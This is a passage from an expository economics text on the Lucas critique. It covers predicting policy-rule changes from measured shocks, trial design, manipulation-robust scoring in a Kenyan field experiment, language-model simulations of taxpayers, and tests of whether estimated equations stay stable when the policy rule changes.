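Past shocks can also predict the effect of a fully announced rule change under two conditions, which McKay and Wolf (2023) set out in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* They use "policy instrument" for whatever the policy maker sets directly, such as an interest rate.

- The policy rule affects private behaviour only through the current and expected path of the instrument. Households care what the interest rate will be, but not whether it results from a rule or from a departure from one.
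- Private behaviour is linear. Doubling a shock doubles its effect, and the effects of several shocks add up.

The method needs evidence on more than one kind of shock. It uses surprises about today's interest rate and also *news shocks*, in which people learn today that the bank will depart from its rule later.

Suppose a rise in firms' costs pushes up inflation at dates 0 and 1 and then disappears. The central bank has been following the rule i = 2·π, where i is the interest rate and π is inflation, and is considering switching to i = 3·π. An analyst has measured the responses in the first three rows of the table, all in percentage points.

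| Event at date 0 | Rate, date 0 | Rate, date 1 | Inflation, date 0 | Inflation, date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shock under the old rule | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.125 | 0.50 |
| Surprise rise in today's rate | 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| News of a higher rate at date 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.25 | −0.50 |
| Cost shock plus 0.15 of the surprise and 0.2 of the news | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The analyst looks for an amount a of the surprise and an amount b of the news that make the new rule hold at both dates:

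date 0: 2.25 + a = 3 × (1.125 − 0.5a − 1.25b)

date 1: 1 + b = 3 × (0.5 − 0.5b)

The second equation gives b = 0.2, and the first then gives a = 0.15. Adding these amounts to the cost shock produces the last row, where the interest rate is three times inflation at each date. The new rule is therefore predicted to lower inflation from 1.125 to 0.80 at date 0 and from 0.50 to 0.40 at date 1.

The figures come from a variant of the three-equation model used earlier for structural estimation, with a coefficient of 0.5 on output and a cost shock of 2 points at date 0 and 1 point at date 1. Solving that model under the new rule gives exactly the same answer, but the analyst did not need the model to find it. The two shocks lead people at date 0 to expect interest rates of 2.40 and 1.20, just as the new rule would. If only the expected path matters to them, they behave as they would under the new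 rule.

An older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, uses only surprises about the current rate. The analyst adds one at date 0 to make the new rule hold then, and another at date 1. The first has to be 0.45, which puts the interest rate at 2.70 and inflation at 0.90. The second brings inflation at date 1 to the correct 0.40. But people at date 0 still expect the old rule to apply at date 1 and don't allow for the tougher response to come, so the method misses nearly a third of the fall in inflation at date 0. McKay and Wolf avoid this error because all their shocks arrive at date 0, so the new rule holds in people's expectations as well as in the outcome.

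The method needs more shocks as the number of dates grows, and an exact answer for any possible rule over 20 quarters would generally take 20 shocks that each move the interest rate along a different path. The analyst does not need to know how households and firms make decisions, or what the old policy rule was. McKay and Wolf (2023) show in their supplement that the method still works if the policy rule changed during the period the data cover, provided private behaviour stayed the same.

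Many standard models of the business cycle meet both conditions, including models with many different kinds of household. So do some models in which people underreact to news about the future or hear of it late. The method therefore does not require rational expectations, but people must misjudge the future in the same way under the old and new rules. If the new rule allows several equilibria, the method finds one of them but cannot show which one the economy will reach.

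### When the rule changes more than the expected path

The first condition fails if people use their knowledge of the rule to interpret what they see. Lucas's suppliers do this when they judge how much of a price rise is local. McKay and Wolf's supplement works through a version of this case in which the government lets total spending respond to output. Suppose local price differences have a variance of 1 and policy shocks a variance of 2.25. If spending does not respond to output, suppliers produce 0.50 per cent more when the price is 1 per cent above expectations. If the government instead cuts spending by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent that output is above normal, the general price level becomes more predictable. Suppliers then attribute more of any price surprise to local causes, and the same 1 per cent surprise leads them to produce about 0.73 per cent more. Every response measured under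 the old rule reflects the 0.50, so combining those responses cannot give the right answer for the new rule.

An auditor could face the same problem. If agents take a stricter audit rule as a sign that the auditor has discovered a common violation, the new rule affects them through that inference as well as through the audit rate.

The condition can also fail when nobody is drawing inferences, for example if firms change their prices less often under a tougher monetary rule. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez's evidence of drifting price-setting parameters is therefore a reason for caution about this method as well as structural models. McKay and Wolf do not use a detailed model of private behaviour, but they still assume that this behaviour is invariant to the change of rule.

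The assumption of linearity limits the size and kind of rule change the method can evaluate. McKay and Wolf recommend the method for comparing rules that respond differently to ordinary fluctuations. They advise against using it for a change in the inflation target, which alters the state the economy returns to after a shock. Without linearity, an analyst would need to know the effects of policy shocks of every size, at every date and after every possible history. Only private behaviour has to be linear, however, so the method can handle a rule under which the interest rate never goes below zero.

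### Too few measured shocks

Economists have measured far fewer distinct policy shocks than an exact answer requires. McKay and Wolf use two well-known American series. Christina and David Romer's shocks move interest rates only briefly, while Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi's move them more gradually and contain more news about the future. Usually, no combination of the two shocks makes a new rule hold at every date, so McKay and Wolf choose the one that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the interest rate and the rate the new rule requires.

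Suppose the analyst in the two-date example had measured only the surprise about today's rate. The best size for that surprise is 0.45, which makes the new rule hold at date 0. At date 1 the interest rate is 1.00 and inflation is 0.50, so the rate is half a point below what the new rule requires. Under McKay and Wolf's conditions, the analyst has correctly predicted what happens if the bank sets interest rates of 2.70 at date 0 and 1.00 at date 1. The half-point gap measures how far that path is from the intended rule.

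McKay and Wolf applied the method to a shock that changes the relative price of investment goods and lowers output, using data from 1969 to 2007. Their two series were enough to approximate several alternative policies closely, including a target for total spending in the economy and a standard rule that responds to inflation and output. They could not reproduce a fixed interest rate, because even the best combination of the two series left the rate well below the fixed level immediately after the shock. The close approximations depended on the investment shock being short-lived. A more persistent shock would require evidence on announcements about interest rates far in the future, which neither series provides.

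Judging by the same two series, policy could have been only moderately better. For a bank that cares equally about output and average inflation, the best combinations would have reduced the standard deviation of output around its normal level from 1.52 to 1.27 per cent, and that of inflation from 1.69 to 1.38. These figures cover only the two kinds of interest rate movement that economists have measured, and a rule that moved rates in some other way might have done better or worse.

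When evidence is scarce, researchers can still use measured shocks to test whether a single policy decision was the best available, as Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters do. McKay and Wolf note that this takes weaker assumptions than predicting the effect of a new rule. In the two-date example, output at date 0 is 2.75 per cent below normal under the old rule and inflation is 1.125 points above target. Raising today's rate by a point would lower output by another 1 per cent and inflation by half a point. A bank that dislikes both deviations equally should cut the rate slightly, because output is further off than inflation and responds more strongly to the rate. One measured shock is enough to show that the decision can be improved. In later work from 2023, Barnichon and Mesters also study changes of rule, and there they too need several distinct shocks.

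Another option, used by Tomás Caravello, McKay and Wolf, is to fit structural models to the measured shocks and use them only to fill in the responses that nobody has measured. The prediction then depends on the model mainly where there is no direct evidence, typically for news about the distant future.

Even the responses economists have measured are uncertain. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) study how a policy maker should allow for this uncertainty when choosing a path for the interest rate. Policy makers usually treat the best estimates as exact, which the paper calls the plug-in rule. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 1 point and estimates that each point on the interest rate lowers it by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.25. Under the plug-in rule, it would raise the rate by 1/0.5 = 2 points. But a larger rise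 magnifies the effect of any error in the estimate. If the bank wants to minimise the expected squared miss and treats the estimate and its standard error as the mean and standard deviation of its beliefs, the best rise is 0.5/(0.5² + 0.25²) = 1.6 points.

Kitagawa and Martinalli compared the plug-in rule with a Bayesian rule that makes this kind of allowance, using simulations based on models of American monetary policy. The Bayesian rule had lower expected losses for at least 95 per cent of the parameter values they tried. Median expected regret, the extra loss compared with a policy maker who knows the true responses, was almost eight times as high under the plug-in rule as under the Bayesian rule when the bank acted through repeated surprises, and three times as high when it announced its path in advance. They also found that a bank announcing a path does not need to separate the individual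 policy shocks, as long as it knows the full range of effects that combinations of them can produce. In the two-date example, the analyst could have measured two different mixtures of the surprise and the news and reached the same prediction.

Kitagawa and Martinalli then asked what the Federal Reserve should have done at the start of 2006, given the data available at the time. With repeated surprises, both rules prescribed interest rates much higher than they actually were, although the Bayesian path was smoother and more moderate. This would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and they doubt that the public would have kept being surprised. With an announced path, for which they had three measured shocks, the Bayesian rule prescribed a moderate rise in rates followed by cuts. The plug-in rule's path differed in both shape and sign from its path with repeated surprises.

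## Trying the rule: experiments, repeated deployment and simulation

If past data contain no suitable shocks, a policy maker can create new evidence by trying the rule on a randomly chosen group. Random choice makes the group similar to everyone else, so the analyst can measure the trial's effect without a model of preferences or beliefs. But people respond to the rule they actually face, and a trial usually covers few people and ends on a known date, so the announced change they respond to may not be the one the policy maker has in mind.

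### Trials that end

Suppose the auditor raises the audit rate from 0.1 to 0.3 with a penalty of 2, so the expected penalty rises from 0.2 to 0.6 a month. Each agent's monthly gain from breaking the rule is fixed, and gains are evenly spread as before. Now add a complication: an agent that starts complying must first buy equipment for 1.2, which is useless to it once the old audit rate returns. Over a trial of T months, a violator does better to comply if

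monthly gain < 0.6 − 1.2/T

In a three-month trial, only agents with gains below 0.2 comply. They were complying already, so violations stay at 0.8 and the rule looks useless. In a twelve-month trial, violations fall to 0.5. Under a permanent rule, they approach 0.4 because the cost of the equipment is spread over many more months.

A short trial can also exaggerate a rule's effect, because an agent that can postpone a violation will wait for the trial to end. Similarly, the firms in Lucas's example hurried to buy machines while a temporary tax credit lasted.

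The American negative income tax experiments of 1968 to 1982 had both problems. Selected low-income families received a guaranteed income, and the payment shrank as they earned more. Most families were enrolled for three or five years. During that time an hour's work added less to their income than it would later, so they had a reason to work less during the experiment and more afterwards. The results would therefore overstate the effect of a permanent programme. But a temporary payment also adds less to what a family can spend over its life. A family that receives $2,000 a year for three years and spreads the money over thirty can spend an extra $200 a year, compared with $2,000 under a permanent programme. So the experiments would also understate how far people work less because they can afford to, and the two errors may not cancel.

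The Seattle and Denver experiment randomly assigned families to different durations, which gave analysts some evidence on the size of the problem. The auditor could do the same. If it saw violations of 0.8 in three-month trials and 0.5 in twelve-month trials, and knew that the cost of equipment alone explained the difference, it could fit the formula 0.4 + 1.2/T, where T is the trial's length in months, and estimate that violations would be 0.4 under a permanent rule.

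### Trials that cover only some people

A small trial may leave other people's behaviour unchanged when a general rule would not. When the auditor chose its own audit rate, doubling the penalty from 2 to 4 left violations at 0.6 in the end, because the auditor cut its audits. Suppose the government first tries the higher penalty on a random 5 per cent of agents, and the auditor cannot tell who they are. It still adjusts its single audit rate, a, until violations average 0.6:

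0.05 × (1 − 4a) + 0.95 × (1 − 2a) = 0.6

The solution is an audit rate of about 0.19. Agents in the trial then break the rule at a rate of 0.24, and everyone else at 0.62. The trial correctly measures this large difference, but extending the penalty to everyone would not reduce violations. The trial included too few agents to affect how often the auditor found it worthwhile to check.

If the government instead picks whole towns at random, each with its own auditor, the auditors in the trial towns will eventually audit less often, and the analyst will find violations of 0.6 in both groups. An analyst who measures before the auditors adjust will find 0.2 in the trial towns and mistakenly report that the rule works.

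Four design choices therefore help:

- Announce the rule in terms that participants understand, so that it does not act as a hidden change.
- Vary how long participants expect the rule to last, and see whether the response depends on it.
- Randomise whole markets, towns or platforms, so that each contains the other parties whose reactions matter. This leaves fewer units to compare, which makes the estimate less precise.
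- Keep measuring until behaviour settles. Enforcement can lose its effect as well as gain it: Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Mushfiq Mobarak found that inspections of Chilean fish vendors could teach them how to get round a ban on selling an endangered fish.

### Modelling adaptation after a short trial

Waiting for behaviour to settle is often too expensive. Toulis and Parkes (2016), in *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory*, propose modelling how behaviour evolves during a short trial, then running the model forward. One example is an online advertising auction whose owner raises the reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept. Revenue may rise at first, then fall below its old level as advertisers lower their bids or move to another platform. The owner wants to compare revenue when everyone faces the new price with revenue when everyone faces the old one, after bidding has settled,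 but a short test on half the advertisers measures neither.

The method uses two linked models. The first covers a few types of behaviour, such as playing at random or responding to opponents who play at random, and gives the probability of each action under each type. The second describes how the shares of those types change from one period to the next. The analyst fits both models to the trial data, then simulates the long run for each rule, with everyone under that rule and the same starting mix of types.

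This replaces one claim of invariance with others. The list of types must be complete and stay the same. The overall starting mix must not depend on who will get which rule, so people must not hear about the change early and prepare for it. Given a group's rule and past behaviour, knowing how the trial assigned people must not help predict what the group does next. The proof that the method finds the long-term effect also assumes that both models have the right form.

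Toulis and Parkes tested their method on data from a laboratory experiment that Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel published in 1992. Forty people had played a two-player game with five possible actions. Half the people played for one set of stakes and half for another. Toulis and Parkes treated the last of four periods as the long run, withheld its data, and predicted it from the first three. They assigned a hypothetical fee to each action so that they could calculate revenue, and repeated the exercise with 25 randomly drawn sets of fees.

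Their method had a mean squared error of 0.045. A naive estimate, the difference between the two groups in the third period, had an error of 0.185. *Difference-in-differences*, which compares how much each group has changed since a baseline period, had an error of 0.361. For one set of fees in their supplement, the true difference was 5.4 cents, but the naive estimate was −5.1 cents and difference-in-differences gave −16.4 cents, so both had the wrong sign.

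The results are encouraging, but the test was easy in some ways. All 25 sets of fees rescore the same forty people's choices, so they are not 25 independent successes. The "long run" was one more period of the same game. Players also met only opponents with the same stakes, so the experiment hardly tested the step from a partial trial to a general rule. Difference-in-differences was at a disadvantage because nobody had played before the stakes were assigned, so an early period of the trial had to serve as the baseline.

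### Models that change the data they predict

A lender that scores applicants tries out a new rule whenever it deploys a new model. Researchers in *strategic classification* study what happens when people can spend effort or money to change the features a model measures and get a better score. One example is Miller and colleagues' job applicants, who contribute to open-source projects because a company counts contributions. *Performative prediction*, a term from work by Juan Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, is broader and covers any model whose use changes the distribution of the data it predicts, whether or not anyone is gaming it. A traffic forecast that sends drivers to another road would be an example.

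The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data, but using the retrained model changes behaviour again. This cycle ends if it reaches a *stable point*, a model that predicts best on the data its own use produces. Retraining then leaves the model unchanged.

In the simplest case the model is a single number θ, which predicts the average outcome, and the prediction itself raises that average:

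mean outcome = 1 + 0.5θ

Each retraining sets θ to the latest mean. Starting from 0, θ becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, halving its distance to 2 each round. The stable point is 2 because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

Retraining converges here because a change in θ moves the mean by only half as much. If the coefficient were −1, θ would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. At −1.5 it would go 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75 and swing more and more widely, although a stable point exists at 0.4. Similarly, retraining a model with many parameters leads to a single stable point from any start if retraining any two deployed models, each on the data it produces, shrinks the difference between them by at least a fixed proportion.

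Even a stable point may not be the best model to deploy. Suppose a lender wants to predict creditworthiness, which equals some natural behaviour x with variance 1, and its score multiplies observed behaviour by a weight w. Applicants push their behaviour up by w × m, where m measures how easily each can do so. The lender can subtract the average push, but m varies between applicants with a variance of 18 and has nothing to do with x. The weight that best fits the resulting data is

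retrained weight = 1 / (1 + 18w²)

The stable weight is 1/3, but a lender that starts with a weight of 1 never reaches it. Applicants' manipulation has corrupted the data, so the first retraining lowers the weight to 0.05. Hardly any applicants manipulate their data at that weight, so the next retraining raises it to 0.95. The weight eventually alternates between about 0.94 and 0.06.

Now suppose the lender commits to a weight in advance and takes the response into account. Its expected squared error is

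(1 − w)² + 18w⁴

This is 0.67 at the stable weight but 0.63 at a weight of 0.27. Retraining takes the current level of manipulation as fixed. A lender that commits to a rule can accept one that looks too cautious on the current data, because the lower weight also reduces manipulation.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated a three-behaviour case chosen to show how badly retraining can go. A model trained on unmanipulated data had a squared error of 0.27 before people responded and 3,961 afterwards. Retraining on all past data cut the error to 626, then to 8.4, and to 2.1 after a hundred rounds. A rule that anticipated the response from the start had an error of 1.9. When each retraining used only the latest round, the weights alternated, as in the lender's case.

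### A field experiment in Kenya

To anticipate how people will respond to a rule, its designer needs to know how easily they can change each behaviour, and can measure this with small trials. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, did so with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app resembled those of Kenyan digital lenders, which use phone records to decide whom to lend to. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out one such lender's algorithm and had taken $30,000 in a day.

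The app recorded over 1,000 features of how people used their phones and set each participant a weekly challenge. In control weeks the payment did not depend on behaviour, while in other weeks a randomly chosen challenge rewarded one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Comparing the weeks showed how much a given reward changed each behaviour. In the fitted model, the same reward per action shifts the number of texts sent about fourteen times as much as the number of calls made. People at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate their behaviour found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

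Björkegren and colleagues then built two kinds of scoring rule to predict characteristics such as income and intelligence from phone use. For the standard kind, they assumed that people would behave as they had in control weeks. For the robust kind, they used the estimated costs to account for how people would respond to the rule, which generally meant giving less weight to behaviours that were easy to change. The standard rule for income, for example, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, and the robust one deducted 0.11 cents.

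In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed they were, say, high-income earners. Some were told only this, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the root mean squared error of the payments, which measures how much they differed from what each person's true characteristics warranted.

| Scoring rule, all outcomes pooled | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
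|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

With the formula disclosed, the robust rules had an error 11 per cent lower than the standard rules (p = 0.021). For income alone the figures were $3.68 and $3.48, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23 per cent. A designer who moved from hidden standard rules to disclosed robust ones would see the error rise by 9.3 per cent.

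This is a stronger test than most in the field, since real people faced both kinds of rule and could profit from gaming them. It also supports a general strategy of using randomised trials of simple rules to estimate how people respond, then using a structural model to predict how they would respond to untried rules. The model correctly predicted that the robust rules would do better, but it greatly overestimated the damage from manipulation. For the disclosed robust rules it predicted an error of $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. For the disclosed standard rules it predicted $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64.

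The phone data were weak predictors to begin with, explaining only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence. Each challenge lasted less than a week, so the estimates describe how easily people can change their habits for a few days. A lender's permanent rule would give borrowers more time and more reason to find and share tricks. But they might also tire of the effort, since texting more for a week is easier than doing it for a year.

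Björkegren and colleagues also simulated repeated retraining with the costs they had estimated. After about four rounds, the retrained model did nearly as well as the robust one, a far milder result than in the earlier simulation. Its performance then began to deteriorate, and when predicting intelligence it eventually did worse than a model that was never retrained. Improvement in the first few rounds therefore doesn't guarantee improvement in later ones.

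When no trial is possible, rough guesses about which behaviours are easy to change can still be useful. One survey asked 171 people how Kenyans would change their phone use for money. The resulting estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change had a correlation of only 0.30 with those from the experiment. In simulations, however, scoring rules built on the survey answers did substantially better than the standard rule for one of two outcomes and very slightly worse for the other.

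### Language models as a simulated population

A simulation lets the analyst try a rule on a whole population, for as long as necessary, without affecting real people. The difficulty has always been making the simulated people behave realistically, and some researchers now use language models for this. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to simulate an economy of 100 workers. Each worker has a short biography and an earning ability drawn from a distribution fitted to American census data. The worker chooses how many hours to work, sees the result and adjusts. Another instance of the model acts as the planner, which sets tax rates in seven brackets and tries to raise total welfare.

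The simulation illustrates why a trial has to last long enough for people to adjust. After a tax change, workers took about 120 steps to settle on new hours. When the planner changed taxes every 128 steps, it reached 90 per cent of the best attainable welfare. When it changed them every 8 steps, it was learning from workers who were still adjusting, and it reached 62 per cent.

In one version, the workers vote at the end of each tax year on whether to keep or replace the planner. Karten and colleagues claim that this mitigates the Lucas critique because it lets the institutions evolve along with the economy. But the problem is how people's decision rules respond to a policy change. The simulation addresses part of this by letting workers choose their hours again after each tax change, and it would do that without any voting. Voting makes the policy rule an outcome of the simulation too, but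 it would not close the gap if real workers cut their hours by 10 per cent after a tax rise and simulated workers cut theirs by 2 per cent.

The researchers largely determine what the simulated workers want. In the basic version, a worker's payoff follows a standard formula in which extra income matters less as income rises and extra hours become increasingly unpleasant. The language model chooses hours that give a high payoff, so the results are only as good as the formula's parameters, as in any structural model. In a second version, the language model also judges whether a person with the given biography would be satisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfaction lowers the payoff. These results depend more on what the model learned in training.

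Language models learn from text that people wrote under current and past rules. A model might reproduce how people behave under those rules without reproducing their reasons, and then predict poorly when the rules change. The auditor's old records had the same limitation, because they fitted both agents who weigh penalties and agents who act from habit. For the same reason, matching the current American income distribution, as Karten and colleagues do, is weak evidence about how workers would respond to a new tax.

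The objection is not decisive, because the text comes from many countries and periods rather than a single regime, and includes people's explanations of why they changed their behaviour. A language model could in principle have learned something about motives from it, but this needs testing. Karten and colleagues compare their planner's taxes with a standard formula for optimal taxes and with the 2024 American federal rates, using simulated workers' responses in both cases. A gain over the formula shows that the planner found taxes that suit those simulated workers better.

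A more informative test would compare predictions with the results of a randomised experiment, as Todd and Wolpin did for a school subsidy. For a language model, the rule change should come after the training data end, since otherwise a correct answer may just repeat published results. Researchers should record the prediction in advance and score the predicted change in behaviour, because a simulation can get the level of behaviour right under both rules when the rule has little effect. The prediction should also be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as assuming no change or assuming the same response as to a similar reform elsewhere.

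Until a simulation has passed tests like these for a similar rule, it is safest to use it only to prepare real trials. A designer can use it to find possible loopholes they had missed, or to choose which rules are worth trying on people. The mismatch between simulated and real agents matters much less when the rule is meant for language models, because the designer can run the trial on the agents the rule will govern.

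## Testing whether estimated behaviour survives a change of rule

When a government or central bank changes its rule, analysts can check whether an equation estimated under the old rule still predicts accurately. The simplest check is to estimate the equation on data from before the change, use it to predict what happened afterwards, and compare its errors in the two periods. Economists have run such checks since the 1970s, mostly on American and British monetary policy, and still disagree about what the results mean.

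Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one:

- **The critique is valid.** If agents look ahead and know the rule, changing it will generally change their decision rules. This is a deduction, so data cannot refute it, though they may show that its assumptions are false in some setting.
- **The critique mattered in a given episode.** Behaviour changed enough to spoil predictions made with the old equations. This is a question of size, and only evidence about that episode can answer it.
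- **A particular structural model does better.** Its parameters stay the same when the rule changes, and it predicts better than a simpler equation. This could be false even if the critique is valid and mattered.

### Superexogeneity

The best-known formal test checks whether an explanatory variable is *superexogenous*, a term that Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced in 1983. A variable is superexogenous if the analyst can estimate the equation without modelling the process that generates the variable, and if the equation's parameters stay constant when that process changes. The equation can then predict the effects of such a change even if it doesn't include expectations.

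Lucas's Phillips curve shows how the test works. In the earlier example, half of any rise in inflation carries over into the next year, and the coefficients in the output equation are 0.5 on current inflation and −0.25 on last year's. Now suppose the central bank adopts a new rule in 1980, after which only a fifth of any rise carries over. The test has three steps:

1. Fit an equation for inflation alone and look for dates when it changed. Here the carry-over falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in 1980.
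2. Add a term to the output equation that equals last year's inflation from 1980 onwards and zero before then.
3. Estimate the coefficient on the added term and test whether it differs from zero.

If suppliers forecast inflation as Lucas assumed, and inflation surprises are as variable as before, the coefficient on last year's inflation moves from −0.25 to −0.10, so the added term has a coefficient of 0.15. If suppliers react to last year's inflation out of habit, the added term's coefficient is zero.

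The first step matters because a stable output equation is evidence against the critique only if the policy process changed. If the equation breaks, that does not prove the critique, since an oil shock in the same year could have caused the break.

### What the early tests found

Carlo Favero and David Hendry reviewed tests of this kind in 1992. They found that in British data, the process generating the money supply had changed without a matching change in the equation for how much money people wanted to hold. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, built a database of all articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They found almost no empirical evidence for the critique and many studies that contradicted it for particular relationships.

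The lack of support is partly due to a lack of testing. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, cite the same survey to show that careful formal tests of whether the critique matters in practice are hard to find. They ran their own tests on American data from 1966 to 1997.

Estrella and Fuhrer first had to establish that the Federal Reserve's policy rule had changed. They fitted an equation for its interest rate to data up to the third quarter of 1979. The equation's typical error was 0.77 percentage points in that period and 1.85 points afterwards. Formal tests for a break at that date were less clear, with p-values between 0.046 and 0.263. They relied partly on history, because the Federal Reserve is known to have changed its operating procedures in October 1979, soon after Paul Volcker became chairman.

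They then tested a backward-looking model, the kind Lucas criticised, in which inflation and output depend only on past data. When they assumed breaks at known dates in monetary policy, the p-values ranged from 0.19 to 0.66, so they could not reject stability. When they estimated the date from the data, the strongest evidence was for a break in 1983, with a p-value of 0.019. People may have taken a few years to believe in the new policy, but a break that late could also have had other causes.

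The backward-looking model also seemed to predict inflation well one quarter ahead. After Estrella and Fuhrer estimated it on data up to 1979, its one-quarter predictions of later inflation had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual figures. But each prediction started from actual recent data, and inflation usually moves slowly, so its recent values are a good guide to the next quarter under either rule. Lucas had never disputed this kind of short-term success. A harder test would run the model for several years on its own predictions.

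### Whether the policy shifts were large enough

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to explain why backward-looking equations seemed stable even though the Federal Reserve's rule seemed to have changed. He simulated economies built so that the critique holds, then checked how often a standard test would detect it.

In these simulated economies, people look ahead, know the central bank's rule and expect it to last. The rule changes after 120 quarters, by about as much as economists estimate that the Federal Reserve's rule changed around 1980, and the simulation runs for another 120 quarters. Rudebusch fitted backward-looking equations to the results and applied a *Chow test*, a test of whether fitting the two halves separately reduces the errors by more than chance would. The test falsely detects a break in about 5 per cent of samples. When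 the rule did change, the median detection rate was 6 per cent, and the highest rate for any combination of model and rules was 15.8 per cent.

A low detection rate can mean that the change is small or that the data are noisy. Rudebusch's average estimates suggest that the change was small. For one pair of rules, the sum of the coefficients on past inflation in the inflation equation fell from 0.99 to 0.96 in a modestly forward-looking economy and from 0.89 to 0.79 in a very forward-looking one. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the effect of interest rates on spending, the detection rate reached 45 per cent in one case but stayed below 23 per cent in all the others.

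He left out constant terms, so the simulations cannot show the effect of a lower inflation target, which he acknowledged was an obvious case of the critique. The shift in Lucas's Phillips curve was this kind of effect.

Rudebusch's other choice concerns policy before 1979. Two of the three studies he drew on estimate that the Federal Reserve then raised its interest rate by less than one point for each extra point of inflation. A response that weak made his simulated economies unstable, so he raised it to 1.1 points and strengthened the later rules to match. He also warned that an equation that survived past policy shifts might be unsuitable for judging a rule outside historical experience.

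### How much a negative result tells

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real change. Suppose the auditor raises its audit rate from 0.10 to 0.12, with the penalty still at 2. If agents act from habit, violations stay at 80 per cent. If they weigh penalties, and gains are evenly spread, violations fall to 76 per cent. The auditor has checked 200 agents under each rate and tests for a difference, accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

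If agents do weigh penalties, the true fall of 4 percentage points is about as large as the standard error of the measured difference (4.1 points), so the test will detect the fall only about 16 per cent of the time. Raising its power to 80 per cent would take about 1,700 checks under each rate. If the auditor had instead raised the audit rate to 0.3, violations would have fallen to 40 per cent, and 200 checks would almost always have been enough to detect the fall.

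Finding no significant difference after the small change is therefore weak evidence about how the agents decide. This result occurs 84 per cent of the time if they weigh penalties and 95 per cent if they act from habit. An auditor who thought the two equally likely beforehand should raise the probability of habit only from 50 to 53 per cent.

Lindé, in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, found the same weakness in the superexogeneity test. He simulated data from a real business cycle model, in which people plan ahead and respond to shocks such as changes in productivity. He changed the central bank's rule halfway through each sample and tested whether equations for money demand and consumption had changed too. The critique was quantitatively important in his model, but the test could not reliably detect it in small samples. This happened even though the simulations gave the tests the best possible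 conditions for finding a shift, as Mollick notes in the encyclopedia article *Lucas Critique*.

Rudebusch objected that models of this type reproduce the actual economy's movements poorly, and that Lindé's policy rules, which govern the money supply, were hard to interpret for much of the postwar period. These are good reasons to doubt that the historical effects were as large as those in Lindé's model. But a superexogeneity test that finds no change is still uninformative unless the analyst knows how often it would detect a change large enough to matter.

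### When the size of the errors changes too

In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (2006, revised 2010), Lubik and Surico identified a reason why the usual tests miss real changes. A new policy rule can alter how strongly shocks affect the economy, which changes both an equation's coefficients and the typical size of its errors. In the earlier three-equation model, for example, the same cost shock raised inflation by 1.00 point under the old rule and by 0.80 points under the tougher one. The Chow test, however, assumes that errors are equally variable in both periods.

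Lubik and Surico simulated a forward-looking economy in which the central bank's response to each point of inflation rises from 0.4 to 1.5, while preferences, technology and shocks stay the same. The typical error in a backward-looking inflation equation falls from 1.55 to 0.65. The ordinary test in effect uses an average error of about 1.2 for both periods, so a departure that should stand out in the calmer later period looks like noise. To correct for this, they rescaled each period's data by the size of that period's errors.

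The table shows how often each test detected the change in 20,000 simulations, each with 82 quarters under the first rule and 61 under the second. Both tests were set to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time.

| Equation | Ordinary Chow test | Corrected for changing variance |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 17% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| Interest rate | 91% | 94% |

For output, the ordinary test finds a break less often when the rule has changed than when it has not, so a negative result is no evidence of stability. The table's first column also shows that a test can easily detect a change in one equation and miss a change in another. This weakens Rudebusch's answer to the objection about power, which was that such tests do find breaks in the Federal Reserve's rule and in several other models.

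Longer samples help only partly. With 150 quarters under each rule, the corrected test detected the change in the inflation equation 78 per cent of the time, but the change in the output equation only 12 per cent.

Lubik and Surico then tested American data from 1960 to 2005. The ordinary test found no break in the output or inflation equations. A test that allows for changing variance found breaks in both and in the interest rate equation. The estimated break dates were 1980 for the interest rate, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output.

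Tests of this second type can give too many false alarms. In Estrella and Fuhrer's simulations, a related test gave false alarms 17 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent. Lubik and Surico guarded against this by setting their thresholds from simulated data without a break. Their evidence that the equations changed is therefore stronger than the earlier evidence that they did not. The cause is less certain. The break in inflation came within a year of the break in the policy rule, but the break in output came almost three years later, and the test cannot rule out other causes.

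The simulated results also depend on how policy worked in the 1970s. If a central bank raises its interest rate by less than one point for each extra point of inflation, higher inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms. This encourages spending, so expecting higher inflation can cause it. Lubik and Surico's first rule allows this. When they instead raised the response from 1.5 to 2.5 points, the corrected test detected the change only 16 per cent of the time for output and 23 per cent for inflation.

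That is much closer to Rudebusch's finding. Both papers suggest that a shift from one rule that keeps inflation under control to another is hard to detect in backward-looking equations. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the Federal Reserve followed such a rule before 1979.

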